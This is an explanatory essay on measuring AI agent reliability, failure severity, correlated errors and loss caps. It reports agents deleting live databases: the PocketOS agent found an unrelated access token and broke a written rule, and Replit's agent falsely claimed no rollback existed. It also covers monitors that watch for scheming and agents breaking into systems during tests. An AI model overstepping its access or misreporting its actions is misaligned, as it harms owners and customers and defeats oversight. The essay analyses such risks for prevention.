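In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack all three. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, nobody can list the web pages and instructions it will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore measured how agents behaved on fixed tasks and don't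 present the results as failure rates in real use.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has a short factual answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing records such as airline bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

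Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

**Consistency** covers whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it attempts a task. For outcomes, a task that the agent solves in a share p of its attempts scores (2p − 1)², so a task it always or never solves scores 1. Two agents can therefore both succeed 60% of the time and have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, whereas an agent that solves every task three times in five scores 0.04, and its owner can't rely on it for any of them.

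**Robustness** compares accuracy under the altered conditions with accuracy under normal ones. **Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.

**Safety** has two measures. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. *Harm severity* is the average weight of the tasks with a breach. An AI judge grades the errors in each of these tasks as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the worst error sets the task's weight. Multiplying harm severity by the share of tasks with a breach gives a risk score. This is the formula for expected harm, frequency times severity, applied to a single task.

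Separating the two measures matters because agents that behave differently can have the same risk score. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 10% of tasks scores 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, and one that commits a high-severity breach in 2.5% of tasks scores 0.025 × 1 = 0.025. The Princeton team also keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

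Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Most breaches were of low or medium severity, and severe ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach for all the models.

Consistency improved little. Even recent models often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders.

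Most agents coped well when tools failed or data changed format, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they had not become better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent must be able to do this to pass doubtful cases to a person. Accuracy rose steadily on both customer service and GAIA, but overall reliability rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA.

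### Did the rarer failures get worse?

In this study, severity per breach did not rise as breaches became rarer, since severe breaches stayed rare while the total fell. For ordinary customer-service mistakes, this is reasonable evidence against the feared tradeoff, in which agents fail less often but the remaining failures are worse.

The evidence is limited even there. Each model attempts 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. A severe breach that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 12% chance of appearing in 130 (1 − 0.999¹³⁰). If a good model breaks a rule in 5% of runs, its average severity is calculated from only six or seven breaches, and some of those will come from repeat attempts at the same task. The AI judge can also misgrade a breach, as the team acknowledges.

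The severity scale has a fixed top, so the worst possible breach counts as only four times as bad as a minor one. Suppose an older agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, costing £10 each time, and the judge grades those breaches as low. A newer agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, costing £100,000 each time, and the judge grades those breaches as high. The risk score improves from 0.025 to 0.01, even though the expected cost per task rises from £1 to £1,000.

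The tasks don't allow large harm either. An agent in the simulated airline can refund the wrong amount, cancel a booking without being asked or reveal another customer's details, but it has no company-wide database to delete or payroll to publish. The test therefore can't show whether an agent's failures would stay small where larger ones are possible.

The study also excludes attacks. Its rules cover customers who seek an exception by pleading, bluffing or threatening to complain, but nobody hides instructions in the data or searches for the agent's weak points. An agent with a low breach rate on these tasks could still have a high one against a determined fraudster.

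### What AI companies publish

AI companies could in principle calculate how often their agents fail in real use, because they have records of the agents' work. In 2026 they published much more about how people use agents than about how often agents fail.

In March 2026, OpenAI came closest to counting agent failures when it described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of *trajectories*, or records of an agent's steps on a task, in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes misalignment such as sustained scheming. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviews interactions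 within 30 minutes of their completion.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the rate was about one moderate alert per 30,000 trajectories, and lower without the deliberate tests. This figure has both a count and a denominator, but it measures alerts rather than failures. The monitor looks for signs that an agent is working against its user or its limits, so accidentally breaking a customer's website wouldn't count. The figure also leaves out cases that the monitor missed.

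By the 3/n rule, zero highest-level alerts in 30 million trajectories would put the rate of such events below one in ten million, if the monitor detects them and future work resembles past work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face four months later were working on a hacking evaluation, so the rate for everyday coding was weak evidence of how they would behave.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much the rate of such events depends on the denominator. It found four break-ins among about 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but all four happened in one narrow kind of test. If 100,000 of the transcripts came from such tests (an invented number), the rate in those tests would be one in 25,000.

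jc-aiwiki reports another figure from Anthropic's study, this time per session. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate suggests real improvement. Interventions are a weaker measure of failure, because a user may interrupt after changing their mind, and may stop interrupting because they have stopped checking.

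### When the rate falls and the total rises

Even a perfectly measured failure rate wouldn't give the number of failures, which also depends on use. Suppose agents fail in one task in 1,000 and people give them a million tasks a year. If a few years later they fail in one task in 10,000 but people give them 20 million tasks a year, annual failures will have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000.

| | Earlier | Later |
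|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 20 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The agents have become ten times more reliable, but the number of failures has doubled because use has grown from one million tasks to twenty million. The total falls only if the failure rate improves by a larger factor than use grows, so with a tenfold improvement, use would have to stay below ten million tasks.

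Different people need different rows of this table. A shop that gives its agent 2,000 tasks a year can expect two failures a year in the earlier period and one every five years in the later one. But an agency that investigates failures has twice as many cases in the later period. If average severity stays the same, total harm also doubles, so average severity would have to halve for total harm to stay level.

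Whether the extra failures make the world worse off depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If people would have done the 20 million tasks and failed at one in 1,000, they would have caused 20,000 failures, and the agents prevented 18,000 of them. If nobody would have done the extra tasks, their failures are new harm, which the value of the work has to justify. Waymo's comparison with human drivers assumes that somebody would have driven the same miles. An agent that answers emails nobody used to answer has no human record to be compared with.

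The same arithmetic applies to the growth of the catalogues. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents first reported in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, a rise from about 5 a month to nearly 14. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which grew from 13 to 77, while attacks grew from 50 to 59. Agent use also grew quickly over a similar period. According to Anthropic, the proportion of GitHub projects that show work by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and the number of Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks early in 2026.

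Neither figure measures the number of tasks, so they can't show whether agents became more or less dangerous per task. If the number of tasks grew more than 2.6 times, reported incidents per task fell. Journalists and researchers may also have become quicker to report agent failures, in which case the true rate could have fallen further. If the number of tasks grew less than 2.6 times and reporting stayed the same, agents became more dangerous per task.

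## How bad a single failure can get

Rarer failures are reassuring only if the harm from a single failure is limited, which is the fifth premise. Physics limits the harm from an aircraft or car failure, but the limit for agents depends on what their owners let them access and how many agents fail at the same time.

### The cap on a crash

A crash can hurt the people on board and the people it hits. The deadliest aviation accident killed 583 people in 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife. The deadliest single-aircraft accident killed 520 people in Japan in 1985. Boeing's record since 1959 averages 47 deaths on board per fatal accident, so the Tenerife collision killed about twelve times as many people as the average one. Car crashes have a much lower limit, since few involve more than a handful of people. Attackers can exceed these limits, as the September 11 hijackers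 did.

A cap on deaths per accident also makes the average reliable. If numbers between 0 and M have a mean of μ, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) can't exceed √(μ(M − μ)). With a mean of 47 deaths and a generous cap of 1,000, that limit is 212. Boeing's average covers 645 fatal accidents, so its standard error, the typical gap between such an average and the true one, is at most 212/√645, or about 8 deaths. A repeat of Tenerife would raise the average only from 47 to 48.

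### What limits an agent

A software agent's failure has no fixed limit comparable to the number of seats on an aircraft, which limits how many people aboard can die. The harm depends on which systems the agent's credentials (its passwords and keys) let it into, what those systems contain, how fast it works and how soon somebody notices.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), adapts the formula banks use to estimate expected losses on loans. Banks multiply the probability of default by the share of the debt they would not recover and by the amount owed. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its *blast radius*, meaning how much the action can reach. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so its value lies in the structure of the formula.

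The probability of a failure rises with the number of steps in a task and with the number of times an attacker tries. Severity is the initial damage times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that someone detects the harm multiplied by the share of it they can then repair.

Suppose the shop's agent spends 200 steps on a billing job and one step in 100,000 is harmful. The job then has a 0.2% chance of a harmful action. Suppose also that such an action costs £100 for each customer it touches, the owner catches three quarters of these errors, and 80% of the damage is then repairable. ψ is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which leaves an average loss of £40 per customer. If the agent can reach 300 customers, a harmful action costs £12,000 on average, and the expected cost is £24 per job. The owner might accept £24 per job, but a shop that couldn't survive losing £12,000 should give more weight to that figure.

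Banks also count part of a customer's unused credit as money at risk, because people in financial trouble tend to draw on it. Nagaraj and Lee treat an agent's unused permissions the same way, so an agent that could delete every file has a large blast radius even if it has never deleted one. They also warn that the factors tend to rise together, in which case multiplying their separate averages gives too low an answer.

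Speed matters because harm builds up until somebody steps in. If the shop's agent starts sending invoices with the wrong price at six in the evening, one every 30 seconds, it will have sent 1,680 by eight the next morning. An employee sending ten an hour would need 21 working days to send that many, and a customer would probably complain before then.

### Typical harm, worst harm and failures that coincide

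People use "severity" for several quantities that can be far apart.

| | Airliner | Shop's invoicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | Damage but no deaths, in about 90% of recent accidents | An apology to one customer |
| Worst plausible harm | Several hundred deaths | A leak of every customer's bank details |
| Systems that fail together | Nearly always one | Possibly every shop with the same supplier |

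The glass-cockpit record illustrates that typical harm is a poor guide to the worst case. The top grade of the Princeton severity scale is too low to capture a catastrophe.

Aircraft of one type also share their faults, but these usually cause failures in one aircraft at a time. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, but the two crashes came more than four months apart because each also required a faulty sensor. Regulators could ground the rest of the fleet after the second crash. If a fault in an agent's model needs no such local trigger, it can affect every copy before anyone has investigated the first failure.

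### A thousand agents

In a *common-mode failure*, many copies of a system fail together from the same cause. Suppose 1,000 shops each have an agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the agents fail independently, about one fails each day. If their failures are perfectly linked, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fails on any other day. The average is one failure a day in both cases. The last column describes a mixture where a shared cause accounts for a tenth of the failures and the rest are independent.

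| | Independent | Perfectly linked | A tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | 4.4 | 100 | 14 |
| Worst day in ten years | About 6 | 1,000 | 31% chance of 1,000, otherwise about 6 |

The mixed group is probably the most realistic and the hardest to recognise. It has a 69% chance of going ten years without a mass failure, and its record would then look almost exactly like that of independent agents.

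A single shop has no reason to care which group it belongs to, since its agent fails on one day in 1,000 either way. The difference matters to anyone affected by failures at more than one shop, such as an insurer with enough staff for ten claims a day, or customers who would otherwise go to the shop next door.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. They use *expected shortfall*, the average harm in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For independent agents, it approaches the ordinary average as their number grows, because good and bad luck cancel out. With 100,000 independent agents, the average would be 100 failures a day and the worst 1% of days would average about 127. Now suppose a shared fault strikes with probability p and costs each agent M, while independent faults cost each agent μ on average. As the number of agents grows, expected shortfall per agent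 settles at

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

where 1 − τ is the share of worst cases and p is no larger than that share. For the perfectly linked agents, M is one failure, p is 0.001, 1 − τ is 0.01 and μ is zero, which gives 0.1 failures per agent. That is 100 times the average, and adding agents doesn't reduce it.

A compromised agent can also compromise others. Suppose each agent exchanges text with c others and, once compromised, compromises each of them with probability q. In a large random network, an outbreak dies out if cq is below 1. Above 1, it can spread to a share S of all the agents, where S = 1 − e^(−cqS). If each agent has ten contacts and a 5% chance of compromising each one, cq is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. At 20%, cq is 2 and S is about 80%. Dividing the agents into separate groups confines an outbreak to one group, unless an attacker starts one in each.

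Interaction alone doesn't produce mass failures in Nagaraj and Lee's model. If agents copy half of their peers' average harm, total harm doubles, but luck still averages out across a large group. Mass failures become possible again if agents defer to each other more under stress, because stress is then a shared cause of failure, even among agents that run on different AI models.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

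Many agents already run on the same few models. Switching some agents to other models would help less if those models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies.

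Random choice is a weak baseline for how often two models should make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured how similar each pair's writing was by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. A model that writes very differently is therefore a better second opinion, but its mistakes still aren't independent.

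Taking a vote among many models runs into the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of its questions, at least one model knew the answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. These models' errors weren't independent, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

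These results come from exams, and two models that share a misconception won't act on it on the same day unless something triggers them both. For agents, the trigger could be a supplier's update or a malicious web page that many of them read. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in financial markets, adds that linked agents change the conditions the others respond to, so errors can compound over time.

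Some philosophers and computer scientists think the worry about uniformity is overdone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere for decisions such as hiring and lending makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and they distrust the quick analogy with planting a single crop. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so part of the agreement between firms may have been correct.

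Using several models instead of only the best one also raises the average number of failures. Suppose the best model fails on one day in 1,000, four rivals each fail on one day in 500, and all copies of a model fail together. If 1,000 shops use the best model, they average one failure a day, and all 1,000 fail on the worst day. If 200 shops use each of the five models, the average rises to 1.8 failures a day, but the worst day falls to 200 unless two models fail at once. Spreading the shops across models is worth it only if 1,000 simultaneous failures do much more than 1,000 times the harm of one.

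### One update, millions of machines

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of threat-detection rules to its software on Windows computers, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

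CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed kept crashing when they restarted, before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. One advantage of software is that a developer can fix every copy at once, but that wasn't possible here because the fault had disabled the machines that needed the fix.

A supplier that runs its agents' model on its own servers could return every customer to the previous version, but it couldn't recall the emails and payments the agents had sent in the meantime. CrowdStrike's customers installed its software to protect themselves, and that may still have been a sensible choice for each of them, but the outage was so large because so many had made the same choice.

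### Why a past average can mislead

Losses have a *heavy tail* when a few very large events make up most of the total. The standard formula for such losses is

Pr(loss ≥ x) = (x₀/x)^a,

where x₀ is the smallest loss it covers and a is the tail exponent. An event ten times as large is 10^a times as rare. With a = 2, that is 100 times rarer. With a = 0.7, it is only five times rarer, so losses of each size contribute about twice as much to the total as those a tenth as large.

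If a is above 1, the average loss is ax₀/(a − 1), which is 2x₀ for a = 2 and 11x₀ for a = 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the average of past losses tends to keep growing as the record gets longer. Real losses are limited, if only by the size of the economy, so a true average exists. But the largest possible events determine it, and the record may not contain one yet.

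A record of past failures can understate the average cost of a failure even when that average is finite. Suppose 999 in 1,000 agent failures cost £1,000 each and the other costs £10 million. The true average is about £11,000. A record of 100 failures has a 90% chance of including no £10 million failure, and its average would then be £1,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

### What cyber losses look like

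Nobody has enough records of agents' losses to estimate the tail exponent a. Losses from hacking, data leaks and computer breakdowns are the nearest substitute, and most studies of them find a heavy tail.

Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied how many people's personal data each incident exposed in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*. They estimated the tail exponent a at 0.7, give or take 0.1, and it was the same for different types and sizes of organisation.

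Financial losses are similar. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports a median loss of $0.5 million and a mean of $22 million for 858 malicious data breaches in a commercial database covering 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 of the database's 132,126 events have a recorded loss, and costlier events may be more likely to have one. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which covers the same years, estimates exponents below 1 across most business sectors and types of incident, and warns that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

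By contrast, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a heavy tail with a finite mean in complaints to the French gendarmerie, the national police force that covers mainly rural areas and small towns. Those complaints probably include more small victims than a database compiled from news reports and official notices. Estimates of a also depend on a handful of the largest events, so two careful teams with different data can easily get estimates on opposite sides of 1.

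The most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), examines more than 150 events with many victims, drawn from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. Four of them, including the CrowdStrike update, had cost at least $1 billion each. The claims didn't show total economic losses, so the study used the number of victims as a stand-in. A power law, the type of formula above, fitted plausibly, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times rarer (an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85).

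Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in those five years would happen about once every 206 years and cause losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. They call this catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with losses in other kinds of insurance. The estimate uses five years of data to project over two centuries, during which the number of connected computers and the number of agents using them will change a lot.

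How far these figures apply to agents is open to dispute. One reason to apply them is that an agent's failure can reach the same things as a hacker, because agents use the same passwords, databases and payment systems. Maillart and Sornette also attribute the heavy tail partly to a few organisations being far larger than the rest and having more to lose. That should hold for agents too, because an agent in a large bank can reach more than an agent in a corner shop.

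However, criminals look for the most valuable target, while most publicly reported agent accidents had no attacker. Companies can also limit an agent's access more easily than a hacker's. Nagaraj and Lee object to relying on past losses of any kind, because attackers adapt and future attacks can be worse than past ones. Catalogues of agent incidents can't yet show how large losses can get. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of their sources reported them.

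### Two deleted databases

The best argument that the harm from an agent failure has a practical limit is that people can undo many of these failures. A company can restore a deleted database from a copy, whereas a plane crash is irreversible. Two well-known deletions test this argument.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told him that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier saved state. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. Neither article says whether every record came back. Replit began automatically separating test and live databases and improved its rollback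 tools.

Kumar and colleagues describe the event as real data loss, so someone who read only their catalogue would overestimate the lasting damage. The agent's false statement was also dangerous, because if Lemkin had believed it and started again, he would have made a reversible harm permanent.

The second case, at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, disrupted more people. On April 24, 2026, the company's coding agent, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete databases.

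One command to Railway, the hosting company, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. Railway kept the ordinary backups on the same volume, so they were lost too, and the most recent remaining copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

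Crane wrote his account before the recovery. Railway also had off-site copies, which it keeps for disasters such as a data-centre failure. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane. Railway's Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called the recovery "apparently in full". Crane, who had been publicly furious with Railway, confirmed the recovery.

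Both cases support the argument from reversibility, but they also show that a copy is of little use to an owner who doesn't know it exists. PocketOS was disrupted for about 30 hours, though the repair took half an hour. Recovering the data also couldn't undo Saturday's disruption for the rental firms. Both are famous cases of deletion, which is probably the easiest serious harm to undo because hosting companies keep spare copies for their own reasons.

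mhsu2112, in *9 seconds*, a blog post with a prototype accident report drafted with AI models, argues that the danger at PocketOS existed before the agent did. A person, an automated script or a thief with the same token could have issued the same command. The agent issued it without being asked and left no time for anyone to object.

### Caps that owners can set

Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on every deletion, whoever requests it, so a deletion can be reversed during that time even if the agent has misunderstood everything. PocketOS's written rules didn't stop the agent. Crane says they forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and the agent quoted the rule back to him after breaking it.

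Narrower permissions would also have prevented the deletion, but Railway and Crane disagree about whether they were available. Crane wrote that every token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one project but didn't make that option obvious.

Backups and delayed deletion don't help with a leak, because the owner still has the data and so does the recipient. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no budget for detection or repair can bring the worst cases of such irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, and that only prevention can. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action. In practice, a company can often hold an email or payment until somebody approves it, which amounts to prevention but uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

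Stopping an agent remotely works best on failures that take hours. It would have limited the 1,680 wrong invoices, but nobody could have stopped a nine-second deletion. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that agents companies put in charge of repairing outages will one day make an outage worse before any person joins in. He expects that people will then have to understand both the fault and the attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents keep trying.

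Financial losses are easier to cap. The shop's payment code rejects any transfer above £500, but an agent making a wrong £200 refund every 30 seconds would still pay out £24,000 in an hour. A second rule, limiting all refunds to £1,000 a day, caps the shop's daily loss much as the number of seats on a plane caps how many people on board can die in a crash. If 1,000 shops use the same supplier and each has that rule, a fault that affects all of them can cost at most £1 million in refunds a day. The supplier's insurer can plan for that figure without knowing why the model might fail, as long as the agents can't change the limit.
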